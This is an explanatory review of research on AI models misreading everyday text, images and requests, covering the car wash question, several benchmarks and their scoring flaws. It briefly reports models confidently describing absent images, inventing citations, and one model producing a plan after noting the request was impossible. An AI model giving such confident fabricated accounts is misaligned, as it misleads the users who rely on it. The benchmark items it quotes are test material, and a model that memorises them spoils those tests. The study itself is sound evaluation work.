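# How AI models misread ordinary text, images and instructions, and why people think they do not

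## What counts as misreading an input

Chatbots and other AI assistants run on models that take in text, and often pictures or speech, and produce an answer. Sometimes that answer rests on a mistaken idea of what a person wrote, showed or wanted. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who gave ChatGPT a passage for grammatical analysis, with quotation marks and bracketed ellipses, and complained that it failed to recognise the passage as a quotation. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an image of a little fox glancing to the left, and on each of three tries they answered that the fox was looking at the viewer. Models can also misread a request. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which most language models advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away,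 although the car has to be there.

A misreading is a response based on a wrong interpretation of an input when people who see the same input agree on the right one. The input must be text, an image, speech or a request of the kind people meet daily. It cannot be something built to deceive a machine, such as an image an attacker made to fool a classifier, or something that takes specialist knowledge to follow, such as a scan only a radiologist could interpret. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a model can misread a sentence whether or not it understands anything the way a person does.

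### Where misreading stops and other errors begin

Misreading is easiest to distinguish from missing knowledge and faulty calculation in school mathematics. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a study of models that solve competition problems in several languages, classifies an answer under problem comprehension when the problem calls for a perimeter and the model computes an area, which is a misreading. A model that tries to find the perimeter but lacks the formula is missing knowledge, and one that sets up the right sum but adds wrongly has made a calculation error. All three can produce the same wrong number, so a grader usually has to read the working to tell them apart. Even then the labels are rough, because in that study another AI model gave each answer only one label, for the mistake it rated most critical.

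Hallucination, the usual word for content that a model makes up, is harder to separate from misreading. In the study by Ojewale and colleagues, one student received invented bibliography entries. This was a hallucination but not a misreading, because the model understood what the student wanted and supplied false material. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, offers a workable test for misreading, which is whether the input alone is enough to refute the output. For example, if a letter gives an appointment as 3 May and the summary gives 5 May, the letter is enough to show the error. The two categories overlap when a model makes up content in place of what the input does or does not contain, as when it describes a photograph that it never received.

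Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. *HalluScope* (2026) adopts a scheme of twelve hallucination types that includes misunderstood queries and arithmetic slips. *See and Remember* (2026), which tests a web-browsing agent, separates hallucination from wrong conclusions drawn from the right page. But its hallucinations include cases where the model's trained knowledge overrides what the page shows, which are misreadings under the definition above. A "hallucination rate" from one paper may therefore include errors that another paper leaves out.

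Refusing a request is also different from misreading it. When one student wanted a solution inside Google Docs, the model could not work there because of a limit of the product. A refusal involves misreading only when the model declines a harmless request because it mistook it for a harmful one. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,077 logs of people working with AI assistants, mostly to find out why users give up. They ended with separate categories for two other problems close to misreading, forgetting (the model loses an earlier instruction) and unsolicited action (it makes edits that nobody requested). A model that drops an instruction from ten messages back may well have handled it correctly at the time.

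### What a model receives

A language model works on numbers rather than words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. It uses the vectors for the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

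A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It needs an image encoder, which divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. In most designs, a further layer then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 vectors. CLIP-family encoders learned to do this from captioned pictures, so one can measure how well a patch matches a piece of text. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses that measure, layer by layer, to flag answers that aren't based on a relevant image. A detail can get lost at this stage, for instance if software shrinks the image before the encoder receives it.

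A model's answer is, roughly, the most likely continuation given both the input and what training made familiar. These two influences can favour different answers. Li and colleagues read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly from seven openly available models. The short distance favoured walking, the unstated need for the car favoured driving by a roughly constant amount, and the stronger influence decided the answer.

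There is a mathematical reason to expect models to misread images. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that a model can ignore the image entirely and still score within I(A; V | Q) of the best achievable score, where I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the question is how many legs a dog has, and 99 of every 100 training pictures show four while the other shows three. A model that ignores the picture and assigns 99% probability to four and 1% to three loses about 0.08 bits per question. If the two answers were equally common, it would lose a full bit by ignoring the picture. So the pressure to use the image is weakest on the questions where an unusual picture would lead the model to a wrong answer. This is a tendency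 of one kind of training, and other training can work against it.

### Five kinds of misreading

The errors in the tests and incidents fall into five kinds.

- The model fails to perceive a detail. Su and colleagues used an image with 106 rings of one colour, and the totals from four models ran from 16 to 171. A panda hidden in zigzag stripes came back as a cat, a tiger or a fox.

- A familiar fact overrides the input. A jagged speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", and the same four models all gave "Grito", Spanish for a shout, on every try. Researchers provoke this error with counterfactual images, pictures of a familiar thing with one feature changed. *CounterCount* (2026) pairs, for example, a cat with one tail and the same cat with extra tails, and keeps viewpoint, background and lighting constant, so that a drop in accuracy points to the conflict with the familiar count. On altered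 pictures, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found, many wrong answers were the ones that would be right for the normal object. Text has its own version: *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) records models that keep to the usual meaning of a symbol after the prompt has redefined it.

- A surface cue overrides an unstated condition. The car wash is one case, and Li and colleagues also mention a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. The unstated fact that decides the right answer is the hidden constraint.

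- The model chooses one reading of an ambiguous request without asking. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes, and the assistant may then face several reasonable interpretations.

- The model answers about an input that is absent. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave this error its name, a mirage: a confident description of an image that the model was never given, for instance because an upload failed. The missing image may be a chest X-ray, but noticing that it is missing takes no medical training.

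An output often fits two of these kinds. When a model reads "cirto" as "Grito", the encoder may have lost the letters, or it may have passed them on correctly and the language model then replaced them with a likelier word. The output is the same in both cases, so Su and colleagues present their examples as descriptions of outputs and make no claims about what causes each pattern or how common it is.

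Ambiguous requests are harder to fit into the definition because people may not agree on which reading is right. They can still agree that the request is ambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of clarifying questions, applies this standard by keeping an item only if a competent assistant could tell from the question alone that something is missing, such as the year or the jurisdiction. Even then, failing to ask is not always an error. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) argues that an assistant may do best to act at once when it is sure enough of the intent or when the user can easily correct it afterwards. The error is to treat an ambiguous request as clear when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

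### Who decides the right reading

The standard of correctness throughout is agreement among people. Su and colleagues gave each question to three adults who worked independently, had 60 seconds, could zoom in on the image and did not know what any model had answered. A question passed only if all three gave the reference answer. When they differed, the team looked for one of four causes: ambiguous wording, several plausible answers, unclear visual evidence, or a plain human slip on a sound question. Questions with any of the first three faults went back for revision, and those that failed again dropped out. Slips could stay after a further independent check. (The 106 rings sit a little oddly with another rule of the same benchmark, which excludes items that need extensive manual counting.)

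Li and colleagues kept a written scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the same action with reasonable confidence, and they excluded scenarios in which both actions were acceptable. This left 100 of the 141 candidates.

Raw agreement can flatter a set of labels. If 95 per cent of the right answers are "yes", two raters who each say "yes" at random 95 per cent of the time will agree on about 90 per cent of items without looking at any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

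κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tests models on pictures of processes at different stages. Raters agreed on 86 per cent of the labels for 120 examples. The researchers assumed chance agreement of 50 per cent, because each picture lies near a boundary between two stages, and calculated a kappa of 0.72, which is conventionally called "substantial". If chance agreement were 70 per cent, kappa would be 0.53.

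Some inputs have no single right reading. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 225 statements first with a photo caption and then with the photo itself. The same five people judged both times whether the statement followed, was contradicted or remained undecided. They were unanimous on 105 of the caption items and 92 of the photo items. Seeing the photo reduced disagreement for 63 statements and increased it for 85. The dissenters were not merely guessing, since average confidence was still 4.67 on a six-point scale when captions split the group three to two, compared with 5.39 for unanimous items. The researchers picked statements that an earlier dataset had marked as undecided, so these shares overstate how often everyday inputs divide people.

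*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for treating such differences as variation rather than disagreement, because "disagreement" suggests that at most one side can be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes raters who hold different interpretations from raters who apply their own interpretation inconsistently. Only the inconsistency is error, so a model that gives the same answer as two people out of five has not misread the input.

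Tests that keep only clear cases provide little evidence about unclear ones. Keeping questions because people did well on them also inflates the human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items under stated conditions. Li and colleagues call their own human reference optimistic for this reason, and Su and colleagues report no overall human score.

### Two questions in one complaint

A popular complaint about AI holds that it misunderstands ordinary things and that people think it never does. The two halves need different evidence.

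Controlled tests give the firmest evidence of whether systems misread, because the right reading is fixed in advance and researchers can change one feature at a time. Their scores do not show how common such errors are in daily life, however. Su and colleagues give this warning about their own test, from which they removed questions that models already answered reliably. Measurements inside a model can help show whether a detail was lost when the model took in the input or overridden later. Incident reports, such as the one about a camera system that flagged a bag of chips as a gun, establish that an error happened and what it led to, but they do not count the occasions when nothing went wrong.

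Studies of products in use are closer to daily life but apply a looser standard. Ojewale and colleagues collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students. The students said 45 had failed in some way, and the researchers attributed 15 of those to misinterpretation and 7 to factual error or hallucination. The students themselves, rather than a panel, determined what their requests meant, which is reasonable for requests. But they also chose which conversations to submit, so the proportions describe exchanges that seemed worth reporting. The count also excludes any misreading that a student didn't notice or signal.

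Those students clearly did not think that ChatGPT never misunderstands, but 25 volunteers cannot represent the public. Surveys can measure how many people say that AI makes mistakes. If a large share say so, it would be wrong to claim that the public thinks AI never misunderstands, but people might still expect too few mistakes. Someone can tell a pollster that chatbots get things wrong and then follow a chatbot's answer without checking it. Overreliance means acting on an AI output more readily than its accuracy warrants. To detect it, researchers need experiments that record what people do with answers whose accuracy the researchers know.

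## Tests with short written questions

Short written questions involve no picture and no long conversation, so a wrong answer has fewer possible causes. The best known, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, spread across social media in February 2026. Li and colleagues report that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

### The car wash question

The widest test of the question appeared four days after the post, in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface. Opper also sells tools that supply models with extra context, which the article recommends as a remedy, so the company gains if readers conclude that models are unreliable on their own.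 It does offer the full data for download.

On a single try, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model. Five models were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were wrong every time, and 15 varied. Overall, the models did about as well as before, with 106 correct answers in 530 calls, or 20 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the single try. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but getting ten out of ten is a harder standard to meet than getting one answer right. Ten tries is also a small sample. A model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right, and one that answers correctly 20 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of getting none right.

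Some correct answers did not come from reading the question correctly. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the single try because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly chose walking even though it had mentioned that an automatic wash might require the car.

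Wunderlich also compared the models with people, which most tests of this kind don't do. Rapidata, a company that collects judgements from large numbers of people, showed 10,000 of them the same question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5 per cent chose driving and the rest chose walking. Seven models did better than that. (The article says that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but its results give 46.) The human result makes it hard to maintain that any human gets this question right instantly, although these people were pressing one of two buttons with no reason to think for long, and someone with an actual dirty car would presumably do better.

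### Is the question unclear?

The human minority lends some support to an early objection that the question is unclear. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one defender of the models, who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The wording leaves open the possibility that the car is already at the car wash. And if an answer is a misreading only when people agree on the right reading, 71.5 per cent is weak agreement. Li and colleagues required four out of five raters to agree, and they list the code number of their own car wash item among the scenarios that failed validation after one rewrite. They don't say why that item failed, and it may have been because the matching version without the catch sounded unnatural, rather than because raters disagreed about driving.

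Adding the missing facts to the prompt tests the objection. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With the bare question, the model never chose driving. When the prompt included a user profile with the car's model, location and parking status, it chose driving 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead gave no facts about the car but instructed the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it chose driving 85 per cent of the time. If uncertainty about the car's location had caused the error, the profile should have fixed most of it. Writing out the task helped much more, which suggests that the model already had the information it needed but did not use it.

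That result comes from one model, with 20 tries per condition, and the fix does not reliably work inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four-step instruction alone produced the right answer in all 100 tries. When the same instruction was placed inside long prompts like those companies use in products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. So a model's score on the question alone is a poor guide to how it will answer inside an app.

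### What distance does to the answer

Li and colleagues looked at the error more closely by varying the distance. From the probabilities that they read in seven open models, they computed a score for each prompt:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The score uses the natural logarithm, so 2.3 means that walking is about ten times as likely as driving. The team put 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, into both the car wash question and a question about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

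In all seven models, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but were lower by a roughly constant amount (between 2.0 and 10.1). If a model had treated the need for the car as a rule, its car wash score would instead have stayed below zero at every distance and hardly changed, regardless of the coffee score.

Qwen3-32B is typical. At 10 metres it scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so needing the car cut the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, but its answer was still to walk. It switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee. A tester who asked about a car wash 2 kilometres away would have recorded a correct answer, though the model gave it largely because 2 kilometres is a long walk.

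Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving at every distance. At 10 metres it scored 0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash. Its preference for walking to get coffee was weak, so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash. Its car wash score fell with distance, as the other models' scores did. In Opper's test, the same model chose driving only once in ten tries. Li and colleagues had it complete a fixed "Final:" without writing anything first, whereas Opper had it supply reasoning. It seems that such a difference can make a passing model fail.

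The other six models did little better when the errand was filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away or replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, they favoured driving on 9 of 108 prompts. However, a conflict between a cue and a constraint does not always produce an error. When the team varied the price of a cheaper business that could not do the job, five of six models rejected it at every price. Their scores still changed with the price, but the constraint had enough influence to keep their answers correct. These tests measure how answers depend on inputs. To study whether a model internally represents the need for the car, researchers use probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

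### Which unstated facts models miss

One errand can't show how widespread the problem is, so Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting cue such as closeness, speed or low cost competes with an unstated constraint. The constraint applies in 142 of the prompts. The team ran each of 14 models ten times per prompt and had another model grade the free-form answers. Two people who regraded 300 responses agreed with that grader about 90 per cent of the time.

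The average score on those 142 prompts was 84.2 per cent, much higher than one would expect from the car wash question, because that question belongs to the hardest group, in which an object has to be at the destination. Models averaged 61.5 per cent on that group. They averaged 93.3 per cent when a precondition failed (driving on a flat tyre), 91.0 per cent when the means could not do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), 83.9 per cent when the business did not offer the service, and 81.7 per cent when the obstacle was a necessary step or opening time. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6 per cent on the hardest group and 84.0 per cent overall. GPT-OSS-120B, which had favoured driving throughout the distance test, had the lowest overall score of the 14 models.

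Accuracy was also higher when the cue was weaker, as expected from the distance test. For each of 19 scenarios, the team wrote a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the strong version, 76.1 per cent with the medium and 84.3 per cent with the weak.

### How a perfect score can hide the opposite error

A model that always recommended driving would answer every question about washing a car correctly, but it would also wrongly tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card. HOB includes rewritten prompts without the hidden constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. The rewrites differ from the originals by ten words on average, so the comparison is imprecise.

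The team therefore built CORE-100, which consists of 100 scenarios in two nearly identical versions. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp. The couch is too heavy to carry, the lamp isn't, and the better choice flips. Ten models chose between two labelled options, seven times per version. Call the action that the hidden constraint requires the constrained action, and let pA be how often a model chooses it when the constraint applies and pR how often it does so when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

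S = pA − pR

Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00, a perfect score on the trick versions, and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, or 0.87 when calculated from unrounded scores. A model that always picks the constrained action has a selectivity of zero because its pA and pR are both 1.00, and a model that never picks it also has a selectivity of zero.

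| | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy over both versions, (1 + S) / 2, is 0.91. It would have scored 1.00 and ranked first of the ten models on a test with only trick questions, but it ranks fourth on the paired test. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the constrained action in both versions, and it did not usually miss a constraint that applied in any scenario. All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed real ones, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters.

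Selectivity counts the two errors alike, though they may not be equally bad. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, so a user could reasonably prefer an assistant that errs towards caution. This makes selectivity a poor measure of harm. It is still much better than accuracy on trick questions alone for measuring whether the answer follows the prompt.

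The models still failed on questions of the car wash type. Across the ten models, pA was 0.73 when an object had to be present and at least 0.92 for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46 per cent of the time on average.

CORE-100 is also relevant to the complaint that the questions are unclear. Another version of each scenario stated the prerequisite outright, for instance that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.87 to 0.98, while an irrelevant clause of similar length (the couch has a grey cover) made almost no difference. The complaint is therefore partly right, since leaving the fact unstated causes much of the difficulty, but the raters did not need it stated.

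Prompts meant to help mostly didn't. Li and colleagues tried three of them on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable gain, of 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised the share of HOB prompts it got right in all ten tries from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent, but the same instruction lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model chose the constrained action more often when the constraint was gone, in about 43 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent.

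Automated graders can make the same mistake. When the team told a grading model which constraint a scenario was about, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. A grader given only the question, the correct answer and the response made no such errors.

CORE-100 also has limits. Claude drafted the scenarios, though people decided the right answers. The text is only in English, and a forced choice between two options is narrower than the advice an assistant would normally write.

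### Do companies patch viral questions?

Once a question has spread this widely, developers can train on it, and a later pass may mean little. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said the car wash question and a similar puzzle no longer work because "it's been learned", but she offered no test to support this. The available evidence is limited and mixed. GPT-5.2 failed all ten tries in February but chose driving in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll on a site the company built after that test. In another session on the same site, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, three models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 first favoured walking and changed their answers only after Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the car would stay dirty.

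Patching can't easily explain why some models passed at the start. Wunderlich published four days after the original post, which left developers very little time to retrain and release five models.

New questions of the same type are more informative than the old one. Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, five months after the question went viral, and GPT-5.4 still chose the constrained action in only 47 per cent of its answers when an object had to be present. If OpenAI did train the model on the car wash question, the training did not carry over to questions about tyres. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every item that required an object to be present right, which looks more like a general ability than a memorised answer. Paired scoring also gives some protection against memorised answers, since a model that had only learned to say "drive" would fail the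 versions where walking is right.

None of these car wash tests covers a model released since August 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is still unclear how often the newest models make this mistake.

### Tests built from many such questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to search the web for help when the internet connection is down. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 39.7 per cent (GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) and 80.3 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering). Newer models were clearly better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 31 points higher than GPT-4o. Questions in which an object has to be present were again among the hardest, with an average score of 40 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect record on the car wash question,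 answered 73 per cent of these correctly.

BrainBench has weaknesses that limit what one can conclude from its results. Tang writes that "every human immediately recognizes" that a rental car has to come along when you return it, but tested no humans, and Opper's 71.5 per cent makes the claim doubtful. On three of the questions, no model ever gave a correct answer. Those questions may be very hard for models, or the answer key may be wrong, and a human baseline would have helped to tell which. The paper also describes ten runs per question but reports totals out of 300, which for 100 questions means three runs. With three runs, each model's score in a category rests on 15 answers, so a single answer changes it by 6.7 percentage points.

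Chris Hay, another scientist at IBM, said that the models failing the car wash question were typically small ones or ones with thinking switched off. Extended thinking added about 3 points on BrainBench as a whole. On questions where an object must be there, it added 13.3 points (two answers) for GPT-5.4 and subtracted 6.7 points (one answer) for Claude Opus 4.6. These results are not enough to show whether Hay is right.

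Scores fall much further when researchers choose questions because models fail them. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and added figures that encourage models to calculate an answer. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go ahead 54.8 per cent of the time. Eight of the 12 did so less than 30 per cent of the time. The team kept wordings that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had handled correctly, so these rates don't measure how models perform in everyday use, as the team acknowledges.

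Many of these failures are not misreadings either. GLM-5.1 noticed that the request was impossible but produced the plan anyway in 44 per cent of cases. The closest measure of misreading is the share of requests that a model carried out without mentioning the problem, which was 31 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32 per cent for GPT-5.5. The benchmark also scores only impossible requests, so it does not penalise a model for being suspicious of reasonable ones, which is the gap that CORE-100 exposed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, scored only 14.4 per cent here, so two tests of what appears to be the same weakness can place a model at opposite ends of their rankings.

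### Changing only the numbers

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a question designed to avoid both objections, ambiguity and memorised answers. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The team wrote four versions that differ in the numbers and in whether brothers or sisters are mentioned first, and ran each many times.

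GPT-4 was almost always wrong with four sisters and one brother (answer 5) and almost always right with four brothers and one sister (answer 2). Each version had 60 tries under each of three sets of instructions, and GPT-4's results varied widely between versions under all three. Uncertainty about whether all the children share the same parents can't explain why a model solves one version and fails another, because it is the same in all four. Memorising the answer to one version might produce this pattern, since it would not help with the others.

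The failure could still be an arithmetic slip or trouble with family terms rather than a misreading. To check, the team kept the story and changed the question. Models could answer when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1, and also requires counting Alice. The models could evidently do each step, but they did not reliably combine the steps when the question took the brother's point of view.

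GPT-4 is now an old model. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do clearly better, but their accuracy still varies strongly between versions of the same question. The reasoning models it names, DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, are also from an earlier generation. The study's lasting contribution is probably its method, since anyone can change the numbers in a simple question and check whether a model's accuracy changes.

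### Familiar readings of unfamiliar words

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models in these written tests. Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions with ideal answers, and six of the contributors scored each response from 0 to 2. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3 per cent of the available points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9 per cent. A good part of the test requires specialist knowledge, for instance of *Othello* or modal logic, so that part doesn't show how models handle ordinary input. No group of people took the test, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human score.

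Some questions involve everyday language. In one, a speaker says there is a lot of backstory to get through, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." That can mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full credit required both readings. DeepSeek R1 answered that the friend was impatient and did not want to hear any of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the friend wanted to hear everything, and it mentioned the other meaning only to dismiss it. Either reading is defensible, and the experts did not check how many ordinary readers would choose each one. Both models were wrong to be certain, because the exchange is too short to establish the friend's mood.

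Foster and colleagues describe models repeatedly giving a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. The models overlooked changes of tense and alterations to famous passages. In one question, they were given Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asked about the effect. All 17 models scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. The average score was 25.4 per cent on the 20 questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. That average includes two models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they scored close to zero on almost everything.

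The answers rarely looked like failures. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded responses to reworded versions of those 20 questions, it gave them 85.1 per cent for relevance and 22.4 per cent for covering what the expert had asked for. Its own answers were among those it graded, and the human scorers could see the models' names, so neither set of scores is blind. In another question, a man in a bright shirt gives a friend a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. GPT-OSS-120B explained that he had bought a vinyl record and given her the track number of a song about a gardener. Foster and colleagues were trying out a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, as a grader, and it gave this explanation full marks.

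## Tests with pictures people find easy

A model given a picture, unlike one given a written question, may lose an important detail before it starts to answer. Test scores can show which pictures models get wrong even though people find them easy, but not whether the model lost a detail in this way.

### A large test with checked questions

HumanSightBench, the benchmark that contains the fox and the panda, has 2,876 questions, each about a single image and with a short answer. Su and colleagues put every question through five checks:

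- The wording had to be clear, for instance about whether half-hidden objects count.
- There had to be exactly one right answer.
- The answer had to follow from the image without outside knowledge.
- Three adults had to reach it independently.
- Nobody should be able to work it out from the question without the image.

Only then did the team remove the questions that models already answered reliably.

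Eight models had three attempts at each question. The score is pass@3, the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once. GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6 per cent, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with 63.9 per cent, and GLM-4.6V did worst with 24.0 per cent. Scores vary much more between abilities than between the top two models.

| Ability (pass@3, per cent) | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
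|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 10.7 |
| Text content | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Single characters | 484 | 53.9 | 66.9 | 19.6 |
| Colour | 156 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 37.2 |
| Charts | 475 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 55.8 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 50.0 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 28.0 |
| Shapes | 247 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 61.9 |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 37.2 |

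No model scored above 27.5 per cent on counting. Before the team updated its results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 61.8 per cent of the counting questions on every attempt, compared with 16.0 per cent of questions overall. Alibaba promotes Qwen3.8-Max as able to rebuild a web project from one screenshot and turn a floor plan into a 3D interior. Someone who has watched a model do that is unlikely to expect it to fail three quarters of a set of counting questions that three ordinary adults all answered correctly.

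Almost half of the benchmark tests reading text in images. Qwen3.8-Max came first on this part with 62.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 58.0 per cent. Both did well on questions about how text is laid out (84.3 and 81.4 per cent) but much worse at reporting its content. These scores look too low to anyone who has photographed a letter and received an accurate summary. They are probably low mainly because of the last step in building the benchmark.

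### What screening does to a score

Removing questions that models can already answer lowers the scores without any change in the models. GPT-6 Astra failed 34.4 per cent of the questions that remained. If the screening had discarded nine of every ten valid questions, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all of those, it would have failed only 3.4 per cent of the full set. If the screening had discarded one in ten, the figure would be about 31 per cent. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they discarded, so readers can't calculate the score on the full set. Even the full set was not a sample of everyday pictures, because the team added some kinds of question after noticing that models failed them.

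Screening also distorts comparisons between abilities. If a model misread one street sign in a hundred and miscounted every second crowd, a test that kept mostly the failures would give it similar scores for both. GPT-6 Astra's 58.0 per cent for reading text in images means that it failed all three attempts at about four in ten of the text questions hard enough to be kept by the screening. It does not mean that the model misreads four in ten signs.

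Rankings can suffer too. The paper doesn't name the models that did the screening, and any model that did starts at a disadvantage, since its own successes are what the team removed. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, part of its 28-point gap to GPT-6 Astra would come from the screening. (The team works at ByteDance, and one of the tested models, Seed-Evolving, appears to be the company's own. It came third.)

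Other conditions also make the comparison with people uneven. The team resized the images for some models but not others, while the human reviewers could zoom in on the original. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked the answers, and the paper reports no manual check of its marking.

### One attempt or three

While screening pushes scores down, pass@3 pushes them up. For question i, let s be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each question then counts as the best of its three attempts:

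pass@3 = average over all questions of max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, sᵢ₃)

A question counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy over the three attempts could therefore be anywhere from 21.9 per cent, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6 per cent, if it got them right every time.

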